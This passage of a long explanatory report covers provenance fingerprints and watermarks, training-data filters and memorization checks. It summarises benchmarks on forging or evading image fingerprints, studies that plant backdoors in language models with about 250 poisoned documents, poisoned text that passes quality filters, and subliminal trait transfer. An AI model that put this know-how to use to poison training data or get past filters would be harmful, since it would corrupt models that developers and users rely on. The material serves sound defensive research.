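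A valid record shows who signed it (unless someone stole the signing key) and that nothing has changed since, but the picture can still mislead. In its security guidance, C2PA gives the example of a camera pointed at a television. The camera signs an accurate record of what came through its lens, but a viewer may still take the picture for a real event.

The hard binding also cannot stop a website or an attacker from deleting the record. The file then looks like one that never had a record, so finding a copy of the record in a repository requires a soft binding. In September 2026, C2PA's list of approved soft bindings contained 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints, according to Kazempourradi and colleagues.

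### From a stripped picture to a candidate record

The following steps are based on a news example in C2PA's implementation guidance:

1. A publisher computes the fingerprint of a finished photograph, includes it in the signed record and stores a copy of the record in a repository.
2. A social media site shrinks the photograph and deletes the attached record.
3. A reader's software computes the fingerprint of the shrunken copy and sends it to the repository.
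4. The repository compares it with the stored fingerprints and returns a list of matching records.
5. The software checks a record's signature, and the reader compares the photograph with a thumbnail stored in the record.

The software can miss a match because the site's changes moved the fingerprint past the match threshold, or because the repository holds the fingerprint of a slightly different version. When Kazempourradi and colleagues added an invisible watermark to registered pictures, 62.0% of them no longer matched their own stored code under ISCC, the only open standard among the approved fingerprints. With PDQ, the figure was 0.3%. A publisher who computes the fingerprint before adding the watermark may therefore make the record hard to find. C2PA also expects many separate repositories to emerge, so the software may search the wrong ones.

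A false match occurs when the repository judges a different picture's fingerprint to be close enough to the photograph's. Cryptography cannot catch this, because the wrong record has a valid signature from whoever signed it for the other picture. The hard binding does not help either, since the shrunken copy would fail that check even against the right record. Only the fingerprint and the reader's comparison link the photograph to the record.

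### How often the search succeeds

In a benchmark published in October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues measured both errors using product photographs from Amazon. They work for a company that makes provenance software, but the company developed none of the methods they tested. They built a reference set of 98,985 pictures, altered 2,000 of them in 35 ways and searched the set for each altered copy. They also searched for pictures that were not in the set, using half of these to choose a threshold that allowed one false match in ten million comparisons and the other half to check it.

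A copy counted as detected only if the right picture ranked first and passed the threshold.

| Method | Type | Right picture ranked first | Detected | Detected with near-copies left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of a 2021 copy-detection contest | Learned copy detector | 91.9% | 75.5% | 21.2% |
| SSCD | Learned copy detector | 92.9% | 71.2% | 21.7% |
| DINOv2, larger version | General-purpose embedding | 87.2% | 65.0% | 19.9% |
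| CLIP, open version | General-purpose embedding | 86.4% | 35.6% | 17.0% |
| PDQ | Hand-designed hash | 57.9% | 49.5% | 21.4% |

CLIP ranked the right picture first almost as often as DINOv2 but detected far fewer copies. It gives high scores to many unrelated product photographs, so its threshold has to be very strict. DINOHash, a 96-bit code derived from DINOv2 and trained to resist attacks, detected 23.7% of the copies.

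These percentages don't predict how many pictures lose their records on an ordinary website, because they weight all 35 alterations equally. Every method still matched nearly every copy after compression, resizing or colour changes. Most misses came from changes to the picture's layout, which affected the hand-designed hashes most. A single fingerprint describes the whole image, so it works poorly when the registered picture is only part of what a reader sees.

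The two best methods are also unavailable to most companies, because their developers trained them on data licensed only for non-commercial research. Among the methods a commercial service could use, DINOv2 had the best result, at 65.0%.

At the chosen threshold, about one search in 100 for an unregistered picture should return a false match. The measured rates were 0.7% for the smaller version of DINOv2 and 1.0% for PDQ. False matches become more common as the reference set grows, so a service with ten million pictures would need a threshold 100 times as strict to stay at 1%. The benchmark was too small to measure detection at that threshold.

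### Near-copies and doctored copies

The last column of the table shows that near-copies affected detection more than the choice of method did. Sellers often reuse a design, for instance by putting one artwork on cases for several phones. Kazempourradi and colleagues removed 6,015 such near-copies from the reference set before the main test, along with 486 of the unregistered test pictures. When they left these pictures in and treated them as different items, every method in the table detected less than a quarter of altered copies. A near-copy can resemble the registered picture more closely than a heavily altered genuine copy does, so a threshold strict enough to exclude the near-copy also excludes the genuine copy.

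They tried a second check, which looks for matching details in the same arrangement in both pictures. With DINOv2, one version of this check cut the false matches from 180 to 104 in 26,820 searches and lowered detection by less than one percentage point. It could not remove the rest without discarding most genuine matches, because near-copies share those details. If the service only needs to identify the design, a better remedy is to group all versions of it under one entry. That does not help someone who needs the record of one particular photograph.

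Different photographs of the same product produced false matches much less often. The highest false-match rate was 0.7%, for SSCD, and DINOv2 stayed at or below 0.3%. This suggests that the known risk of general-purpose embeddings confusing two views of one object is manageable, at least for product photographs with a strict threshold.

Doctored pictures are a more serious problem for provenance. SSCD still matched an edited picture to the original in 99% of cases when the edit changed 1% of the picture, and in 33% of cases when it covered a quarter. A small edit can reverse the meaning of a news photograph, and the altered version will usually still lead to the genuine photograph's record. This happens when the fingerprint works as intended, so it doesn't require an attack.

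This helps readers if the software shows the original, because they can see the change, but it misleads them if the software shows only the photographer's name and a mark of authenticity, which make the fake more credible. Software with access to the original can also look for the altered area automatically. The first step is to line up the edited picture with the original, which a standard method did for 95.6% of the edited pictures in the benchmark.

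### Forged matches and evasion

C2PA's security guidance describes two ways to exploit a collision. In one, an attacker creates a fake whose soft binding matches that of a genuine picture, so a search for the fake returns the genuine picture's record. In the other, the attacker registers a misleading record for a different file whose soft binding matches the genuine picture's. Anyone who looks up the genuine picture may then receive the misleading record.

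For both threats, the guidance only refers to C2PA's advice on soft bindings. That advice is to check every match, for example by having a person look at the thumbnail, and never to use a soft binding in place of a hard one. A visual check works well against a fake that looks nothing like the original. It protects less against a misleading record, because the attacker wrote that record. The reader also has to decide whether to trust the record's signer.

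The attacker's position is stronger than it was with NeuralHash. Apple encrypted its reference set, but a C2PA record can contain its own fingerprint in readable form, and the genuine picture is usually public too. To protect privacy, C2PA also recommends computing the fingerprint on the reader's device, so that the picture does not have to leave it. As in Apple's plan, this gives outsiders the fingerprinting function.

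Kazempourradi and colleagues tested attacks on 100 registered pictures per setting. In the table, a step is 1/255 of the range between the darkest and brightest values of a colour.

| Attacker's access | Aim | Largest change allowed | Learned fingerprints | Hand-designed hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Evasion | 2 steps | 100% for DINOv2, CLIP, SSCD and the contest winner | PDQ: 22%; ISCC: 81% |
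| White-box | Evasion | 8 steps | Already 100% at 2 steps | PDQ: 97% |
| White-box | Targeted collision | 8 steps | Contest winner: 100%; SSCD: 97%; DINOv2: 36%; CLIP: 5% | PDQ: 6% at 16 steps; ISCC: 4% at 16 steps |
| Other public models only | Evasion | 8 steps | Succeeded against DINOv2 and SSCD; contest winner: 10% | PDQ: 0% |

A targeted collision counted only if the chosen picture ranked first in the full reference set and passed the threshold. That threshold allowed ten times as many false matches as the main one, so collision rates would be somewhat lower under the main threshold. Even so, the two methods that were best at finding altered copies were also the easiest to forge. Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute this to how smoothly the methods' similarity scores respond to pixel changes.

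The last row is less alarming than it looks because the attacker prepared the changes on three public models, including DINOv2 and SSCD. Success against those two was therefore almost a white-box result. The rates for the contest winner and PDQ, which were not among the three, better indicate how an attacker would do without knowing which model a service uses. The benchmark did not test an attacker who sends many altered pictures to a repository and learns from its answers, although a public lookup service would allow this.

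For sound and video, attackers often need no knowledge of the model. Kazempourradi and colleagues searched through simple changes that ordinary editing software can make and found that small ones broke most of the matches. The smallest effective change was sometimes hard to notice.

### Watermark detectors are often learned too

Unlike a fingerprint, which is computed from what is already in a picture, a watermark is a faint pattern added to the picture to carry chosen bits, usually an identifier for the provenance record. Many current systems use two neural networks trained together, one to hide the bits and one to read them after compression or resizing. Like NeuralHash, the reading network produces bits for any picture, including an unmarked one.

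Whether this causes false matches depends on what the software does with the bits. TrustMark, a learned watermark, hides 100 bits, of which 61 carry the identifier and most of the rest are used to correct errors. Its detector reports a watermark whenever it can correct the bits to a valid message. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran four versions of it on 85 unmarked photographs, each in its original form and after three ordinary changes. The detector reported a watermark in at least one form of 5.9% to 15.3% of the photographs, depending on the version. Error correction makes such mistakes likely because it accepts many strings of bits that are only close to a valid message.

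The rate falls sharply if the software knows which message to expect, for instance because it already has a candidate record. It can then require at least 74 of the 100 bits to match. If the bits of an unmarked picture behave like coin tosses, the chance of this is:

p = [C(100, 74) + C(100, 75) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2^100 ≈ 8.3 × 10^-7

None of the 85 photographs passed this test. A sample this small can only show that the true rate is probably below about 4%. The figure of less than one in a million therefore depends on the coin-toss assumption, and the measured bits were consistent with that assumption.

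Software without a candidate record can still check whether the identifier it has read exists in a repository. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes a service that takes a TrustMark identifier and returns the matching records. A 61-bit identifier has about 2.3 × 10^18 possible values, so a repository with a billion records would use only one in 2.3 billion of them. If false identifiers are spread evenly, a false alarm would almost never lead to a record. A false alarm would do more harm in a tool that treats any detected watermark as proof that AI made the picture. Shorter identifiers also offer less protection. AudioSeal, a watermark for sound, carries only 16 bits, which allow 65,536 identifiers.

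Checking an expected identifier guards against accidents but not forgery, because anyone with the detector can read the identifier from a marked picture. A detector that also depends on a secret key is harder to attack, since an outsider cannot run it privately or calculate its gradients. But the key does not stop someone from copying the hidden pattern to another picture, and a public service that uses the key still reveals the result of each check.

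Secret keys can protect fingerprints in a similar, limited way. Kazempourradi and colleagues multiplied DINOv2's embedding by a secret table of random numbers and kept only the signs, much as NeuralHash does with its planes. They then trained a network to reconstruct small pictures from fingerprints. Reconstructions from the ordinary embeddings identified the right one of 5,000 pictures 1.7% of the time, about 85 times the rate expected by chance. A network trained with the wrong key did no better than chance on the secret codes. So the key protected the pictures' privacy in this test, but it lowered detection from 61.2% to 51.9%. Collisions in the public encoder also still carry over to the code under every key.

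Watermarks and fingerprints also miss different copies. The TrustMark watermark recovered the identifier from 62% of altered pictures and the DINOv2 fingerprint identified 61%, while at least one of them succeeded for 69%. For sound, the best fingerprint outperformed the watermark (67% against 24%). For video, the watermark passed its check for 92% of copies, and the fingerprints added almost nothing. These tests covered routine alterations, not deliberate attempts to remove a watermark.

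### When a record and a watermark disagree

A file can point to two different records of its history. C2PA's specification for lookup services describes an attacker who replaces the record attached to a journalist's photograph but leaves the watermark in place. The new record is valid because the attacker signed it, and the watermark still leads to the original record, which is also valid. Software can detect the conflict but can't resolve it, so the reader has to decide which signer to believe. An earlier timestamp on one of the records can help.

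In a harder case, the attacker deletes the record, makes the watermark unreadable and adds a new watermark that leads to a false record. The software then has no conflict to detect. C2PA's example relies on the reader noticing that the record carries the attacker's name instead of the journalist's, which will not help someone who recognises neither name. A fingerprint search could still find the journalist's original record.

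An attacker can also copy a watermark from a genuine picture onto a fake. To catch this, C2PA suggests storing the genuine picture's fingerprint inside its signed record. The software uses the watermark to find the record, then compares the stored fingerprint with that of the picture being checked. If they differ, the picture has changed or the watermark came from another picture. In 2024, Collomosse and Parsons called this combination of signed record, watermark and fingerprint the three pillars of provenance.

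Using a fingerprint to check a record that the watermark has already found is much easier than using one to search a repository. The software makes one comparison instead of millions, so a larger reference set no longer produces more false matches. A wrong result also does less damage, because the fingerprint can only cast doubt on that record. The check still depends on how well the fingerprint resists targeted collisions. Based on the benchmark's figures, PDQ would be safer for this check than the contest winner, but it would also raise more false alarms about genuine copies with a changed layout.

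Provenance signals can mislead even when they are all correct. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph. The tool correctly adds a watermark and a record of its involvement. A simple checker might then report that the photograph is AI-generated, which would discredit a real event. The report recommends showing readers the original and the edited area so that they can judge whether the edit matters.

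### How much confidence a match deserves

A report from Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, is cautious about what the technology can do. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from checking a file's record, watermark and fingerprint. Only 20 of them justified high confidence. In each of those, either the attached record was valid and its exact hash matched the file, or a watermark led to a stored record whose exact hash matched the file. They conclude that fingerprinting is "not a viable path to high-confidence validation", citing collisions, attacks and the cost of having people review matches. They still consider fingerprints useful to forensic investigators.

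Both high-confidence cases rely on the exact hash for certainty, and the watermark only helps to find the record. A copy that a website has shrunk or recompressed would fail the hash check even if its watermark is intact. If checking tools showed the public only high-confidence results, as Young and colleagues recommend, they would avoid most false matches but show nothing for many of the copies that soft bindings were meant for. Young and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that people may come to distrust genuine pictures that have no record.

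These sources disagree less about fingerprints than they seem to. Microsoft's report rejects them as proof, the three-pillar design uses them to cast doubt on a copied watermark, and C2PA recommends that a person review what a fingerprint search finds. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend treating a match as a pointer to a possible record, never as evidence of authenticity. None of them supports a tool that displays someone's credentials based on a fingerprint alone.

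### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that AI generated or manipulated it. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. According to Kazempourradi and colleagues, an amending law gave providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. That period has ended, so the duty now applies to those systems too.

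The Act doesn't specify a technique or set a limit on missed or false matches. A fingerprint alone would probably not satisfy it, because storing a fingerprint doesn't mark the output. Signed records and watermarks do, but signed records are easy to delete and watermarks can fail under attack. Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers to be able to defeat all three methods.

Laws can also make attacks easier. Young and colleagues describe a California law that requires providers to offer the public a tool for detecting their systems' output. An attacker could submit altered files to such a tool until one passes. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that companies add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before opening their detectors to the public.

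Text is the hardest output to mark. Young and colleagues note that signed records work only in formats that can hold them, such as PDF and Office files, and that paraphrasing can defeat text watermarks. A provider could instead store an embedding of everything its model writes and search that collection for matches to a suspicious passage. A paraphrase keeps much of the original meaning, so its embedding may stay close enough to match. But two people who answer the same question may also write similar things, so a search loose enough to catch paraphrases could wrongly attribute human writing to the model. The search would also miss text from other providers' models, and the provider would have to keep a lasting trace of what its model wrote for each user.

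## Can bad examples pass a dataset filter built on embeddings?

Bad examples do get through dataset filters built on embeddings, often without anyone having disguised them. It is less clear how much worse the filters would do against a determined adversary, since few researchers have tested that. These filters screen pictures and documents before a model learns from them. Their mistakes are harder to undo than those of provenance tools, which deal with files already published, because deleting an example later does not change a model that has already learned from it.

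### How filters use embeddings

The German non-profit LAION built LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to pictures on the web, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION used CLIP to compare each picture with its caption and dropped pairs whose similarity fell below a cut-off. This removes mismatches, such as a picture of an ant with a caption about fruit.

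Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way* reports that 16% of the pictures scored within 0.01 of the cut-off, so raising it by 0.01 would have removed about 937 million pairs. A high score is also weak evidence of a good example, because the highest-scoring pictures tended to contain their own caption as text. A filter using the same version of CLIP would probably also keep many of the nearly blank images that Gupta and colleagues matched to captions.

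LAION also trained a classifier that uses a picture's CLIP embedding to estimate the probability that the picture is unsafe, mainly meaning sexually explicit. In an online discussion, *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, a LAION member wrote that filtering out every example was impossible without people to review each picture and a detector free of edge cases and adversarial examples.

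Embeddings can also reveal near-duplicates. Comparing every pair in a set of a million items takes about 500 billion comparisons. SemDeDup first groups items with similar embeddings into clusters, then compares only items in the same cluster. Splitting the million items evenly into 10,000 clusters would leave about 50 million comparisons. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes using this approach on videos, with 10,000 clusters, to remove about 30% of the training data.

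Comparing documents only within clusters can miss duplicates, because two copies may fall into different clusters. According to *CuraWeb* (2026), text filters also remove too many useful documents near the similarity threshold, because they typically discard any document whose cosine similarity to another is above a fixed value such as 0.95. *CuraWeb* replaces this rule with a weighted vote for similarities between 0.90 and 1.00, which preserved many technical documents.

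### The search for abuse images in LAION-5B

Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023) that LAION-5B contained links to many hundreds of known child sexual abuse images. Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, could not legally look at such images, and so submitted links to a PhotoDNA service and passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which was allowed to check them.

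Thiel explained the procedure in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

1. The team started with pictures that LAION's own classifier had rated as most likely to be unsafe, and checked them with PhotoDNA.
2. For each confirmed match, the team searched the dataset for pictures with similar CLIP embeddings and checked those with PhotoDNA too.
3. A classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn looked for abuse images that were not on any list, and the Canadian centre reviewed the pictures with the highest scores.
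4. The team compared exact codes stored in the dataset with a list of known images from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

The study found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

In one part of the dataset, the first step had found 27 matches. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the second step, which used embeddings to search for neighbours of those matches, produced 2,773 candidates. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of those. Some pictures appeared several times, so the 88 matches represented 43 different images.

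PhotoDNA therefore matched about 4.5% of the neighbours that were still online to known abuse images. Across the whole dataset, the study found only about one suspected instance per 1.8 million links. Some of the unmatched neighbours may have been new abuse images, while others may only have had a similar subject. The embeddings were very useful for deciding where to look, but they could not determine whether a picture showed abuse.

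| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Identical files on a list | Any altered copy, and anything not on the list |
| PhotoDNA | Listed images and many altered copies | Heavily altered copies, and anything not on the list |
| Search for neighbours | Pictures with similar content, listed or not | Pictures unlike any confirmed match |
| Classifier | New pictures that resemble its training examples | Pictures that score below the threshold |

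A hash list cannot identify new material because someone has to find an image, confirm what it shows and add its fingerprint before anything can match it. Unlike a collision or evasion, this problem occurs even when the fingerprint works perfectly, and changing the match threshold would not help.

The true number of abuse images was probably higher. The team described its count as a significant undercount because of dead links, incomplete hash lists and inaccurate classifiers. About 30% of the links it checked no longer worked, although developers might have downloaded the pictures before the links broke. Thiel told Hendrix that the total could be two to five times what the study had found, but called this a gut feeling.

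### What LAION removed

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had computed an exact code for every picture in early 2023, so it could check for matches without opening any of the links. LAION (2024) compared these codes with 16.2 million hashes of images and links from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, as well as hashes from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported.

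LAION's claim that 2,236 is a strict upper limit on the links to abuse images known to its partners is too strong. Its comparison used exact codes, so it would have missed any altered copy that was not itself on a list. Thiel's PhotoDNA search could find altered copies, but it covered only part of the dataset. LAION also notes that many of the 2,236 links were probably dead.

The cleaned version also excludes about 65 million pictures that had an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious words in their captions. That is roughly 29,000 excluded pictures for every suspected link. LAION chose 0.95 because nearly all the matches scored above 0.99. LAION reports that the lowest score among them was 0.95, although in the same post it mentions 92 pictures from Thiel's study that scored lower. A stricter version of the dataset lowers the cut-off to 0.45 and excludes 176 million pictures.

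Removing tens of millions of harmless links along with the illegal ones also made the illegal ones much harder to pick out. Anyone can find the removed links by comparing an old copy of the dataset with the new one. If only the illegal links had been removed, that comparison would have shown people where to find abuse images.

LAION concluded that current filters are not reliable enough on their own and recommended that anyone building a dataset from the web get hash lists from expert organisations. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* gives similar advice. Hash lists would have caught many of the known images before LAION released the dataset, but detecting new images would still have required a classifier or a person.

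Cleaning the dataset did not change existing models. In the ABC News article *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised the improvements but said the next step was to withdraw models that could still produce abuse images.

Removing known abuse images also does not stop an image generator from combining separate concepts that it learned from legal pictures. Child safety groups therefore recommend removing all pictures of children from datasets that contain adult sexual content. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 automated ways to find pictures of children, using the images, their captions or both. The best one found 94% of them. In a dataset with billions of images, it would miss millions of pictures of children, even if nobody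 had altered them to evade the filter.

### Filtering hazardous knowledge out of text

Training data filters for language models are meant to remove documents that could teach a model something dangerous, such as how to make a biological weapon. Two studies from August 2025 measured how this filtering affects the trained model.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-stage filter. The first stage searches each document for listed technical terms. Only documents with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data, go on to the second stage, where a classifier, a small language model trained on labelled examples, scores the whole text. As a result, filtering takes less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model, but a document with fewer than two listed terms never reaches the classifier, however hazardous it is.

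The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. On questions about hazardous biology without answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. They also withstood further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

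This is good evidence that filtering works, but weaker evidence that learned filters do. The strong version of the filter used only the word list and removed every document the list flagged. The weak version did the same for most of the training data and used the classifier only in a final training phase, where it cut the share of removed documents from about 9% to 5%. The classifier mainly spared harmless documents that the list had flagged, and most of the filtering did not use embeddings.

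Anthropic relied more heavily on learned classifiers in the second study, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. The researchers compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they had language models write harmful and harmless examples, and rated most of the classifiers by their F1 score:

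F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best classifier, a large language model given written instructions, scored 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the full training data.

The filter had a modest effect on the main model. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The model's scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

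Adding the classifier with the best F1 score as a second step made the result worse. The model then did slightly better on the hazardous questions than it had without any filter. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones they had used to rate the classifiers. A filter can therefore score well on test documents and still work poorly on real ones, even when nobody is trying to fool it.

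Even an accurate filter will also flag mostly harmless documents if harmful ones are rare enough. Suppose that a classifier catches 94% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision, recall and F1 score are all 94%. If only one document in 1,000 is harmful, a million documents contain 1,000 harmful ones, of which the classifier catches 940. It also flags 59,940 harmless documents, so its precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) falls to 1.5%. A developer can adjust the threshold to flag fewer harmless documents, but will then miss more harmful ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, which could preserve the harmless parts of a flagged document.

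Neither study provides much evidence about whether someone could deliberately evade the filter. O'Brien and colleagues attacked the trained models rather than the filter, and Chen and colleagues report no test with altered documents. This omission is reasonable for most hazardous text, because its writers were not thinking about AI training. It matters much more for poisoned data, which someone writes or alters to change how a model behaves.

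### Why an average says little about poisoned data

Imagine a filter that catches 99.9% of a million bad documents. The number it misses is:

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 1,000

The harm from 1,000 missed documents depends on what they contain. A model may learn little from scattered fragments of hazardous knowledge, but far fewer than 1,000 documents could be enough to teach it a hidden behaviour if they all demonstrate that behaviour.

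Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to give a language model a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding documents designed to make a model produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared in its input. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents.

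Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the number needed stays nearly constant, an attacker can hide the same few documents among more text in a larger dataset. Developers had often thought of poisoning as a percentage of the data, which suggested that larger datasets would be safer.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment where the trigger made the model switch languages, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

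Suppose that 250 of the million bad documents always pass the filter because someone wrote them to look acceptable, while the filter still catches 99.9% of the rest. It would catch 998,750 documents, or 99.875%, which rounds to 99.9%. Its average catch rate would look unchanged, even though it had missed every document designed to get past it. Only a separate test on such documents could reveal the problem.

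### Tests with poisoned data

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested data filters on Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately corrupted text meant for the programs that collect AI training data. A widely used quality classifier rated 42.6% of this text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. The study also compared poisoned datasets from earlier research with clean versions of the same data, and the shares that survived filtering never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

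*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a similar result for web comments. Only 7.2% of natural comments survived the extraction and quality filters, and replacing them with adversarial comments did not significantly change that rate. The filters removed most of the poison only because they removed most comments of any kind.

Filters for unusual examples did no better in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026). The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples, then tried a language model that judged quality and three anomaly detectors that use learned representations of text. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which looked like normal questions and answers.

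*Winter Soldier* (2025), by contrast, found that a quality classifier rated all of its poisoned texts as low quality. But the researchers had not tried to make the texts look natural, so the result shows that filters can catch undisguised poisoning. They expected that further work could make the texts harder to spot.

Most of these failures are not collisions in the sense used for NeuralHash. The quality classifiers selected for well-written text, and much of the poisoned text was well written. An embedding can accurately represent a document's style and subject without indicating that a fact is wrong or that a phrase is a trigger. A better encoder would not necessarily help, because the filter measures the wrong property.

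These tests are also weaker than the step-by-step attacks on image fingerprints. Such an attack on a dataset filter is plausible for pictures because anyone can put a picture on the web, a filter built on CLIP uses a public encoder, and no one can review billions of pictures by hand afterwards. An attacker's picture would still have to survive resizing and other routine processing, and then affect what the model learns.

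Older research shows that an embedding collision in the training data can itself cause a classifier to mislabel a picture. In *Poison Frogs!* (2018), Shafahi and colleagues slightly altered a correctly labelled training picture so that its embedding lay close to that of a different picture, the target. When they retrained the last layer of an image classifier with the altered picture added, the classifier could give the target the wrong label. A person checking the training data would have seen an ordinary picture with the right label. The single-picture result relied on a fixed, known encoder, so it does not show that one picture could do the same to a large model trained from scratch.

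### When nothing is wrong with the filter

Training data can also change a model's behaviour when every example is harmless and the filter makes no mistake. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, one language model passes a trait to another through data that has nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced the effect in four steps:

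1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

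The student often named the teacher's animal. The filter removed everything but numbers, as it was supposed to, so there was no false or missed match. The trait affects which numbers the teacher chooses, and the student picks up that pattern. As *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes, data that looks harmless can therefore cause unintended behaviour that inspecting its meaning would not reveal.

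Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a training method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on, and it was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended on giving the student the same general instructions in training and testing. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched, but in 12.9% when the researchers left them out of the test. Without the special training, the rate was 8.9%.

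The effect can still be very strong. With a different set of matching instructions, students mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of their answers. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI models that they trained through the company's online service, but the company does not disclose the training method. It is therefore hard to say how often subliminal learning would occur in commercial practice.

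*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) mentions a defence that averages a model's internal representations over an entire dataset and checks the average for signs of a trait. This can detect a pattern too faint to see in any one list of numbers, which a filter that judges examples one at a time cannot do. Another defence, inoculation prompting, adds the teacher's original instruction to the training examples, but the developer has to know that instruction.

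## Can a memorization check miss a copy or report a false one?

A memorization check looks for copies of training items in a model's outputs. It can miss a copy or report a false one, and these errors usually happen without anyone trying to fool it. They matter for copyright and for the privacy of people whose pictures or writing were in the training data. They also matter for test scores, because a model that has already seen the questions may look more capable than it is.

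### How a check works

Researchers have no agreed definition of memorization. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, count a training picture as extracted if someone can get an image generator to produce a near-copy without supplying the picture itself:

distance(training picture, output) ≤ δ

Here δ is the match threshold, and the tester chooses both the threshold and the way of measuring distance. A typical check has five steps:

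1. Generate many outputs, often using captions from the training data as prompts.
2. Compute an embedding of each output and each training item.
3. Find the training item whose embedding is closest to that of each output.
4. Flag the output if the similarity passes the threshold.
5. Look at the flagged pairs and decide which are really copies.

The fingerprint causes only some of the missed copies. A model may reproduce a picture only in response to a prompt that nobody tried, or the original may be in a part of the training data that nobody searched. Outsiders often cannot search the data at all, because the developer keeps it private.

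### Why SSCD detects copies better than CLIP

Most studies of image generators use SSCD for the comparison. Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, trained it much as Apple trained NeuralHash. They made the altered copies by blurring and rotating pictures, adding text and emoji, and mixing in parts of other pictures. They also added a penalty for crowding:

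penalty = −average of log(distance to the nearest different picture)

The logarithm changes fastest near zero, so the penalty mainly separates pictures whose embeddings are very close, such as two photographs of similar birds. As Pizzi and colleagues gave the penalty more weight, the network became better at detecting copies and worse at recognising categories. Recognising categories is easier when the embeddings of all bird pictures are close together, but a copy detector should keep them apart unless one picture is a copy of another.

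Because CLIP learned from captions, a high CLIP similarity mostly means that two pictures share a subject. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) compared the two models on several search tasks. A score of 100 means that the right pictures always ranked first.

| Task | CLIP | SSCD |
|---|---|---|
| Find other photographs of the same Paris landmark | 68.9 | 45.8 |
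| Find the source of an object or background pasted into another picture | 20.4 | 67.0 |
| Find the source of a square patch after an image generator has filled in the rest | 8.8 | 96.1 |

Pizzi and colleagues warn that SSCD is imprecise on pictures containing only text, may mistake different photographs of the same landmark for copies, and has trouble with copies that fill only a small part of a picture. They say precise matching often requires a second check.

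### Two very different counts for one image generator

In one of two early studies of copying by the same version of Stable Diffusion, Somepalli and colleagues generated pictures from 9,000 random captions and compared them with 12 million training pictures. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5. They saw a significant amount of copying among these, including a sofa that kept reappearing, but 1.88% is the share of outputs flagged, not the share confirmed as copies. Their search also covered less than 0.6% of the training data.

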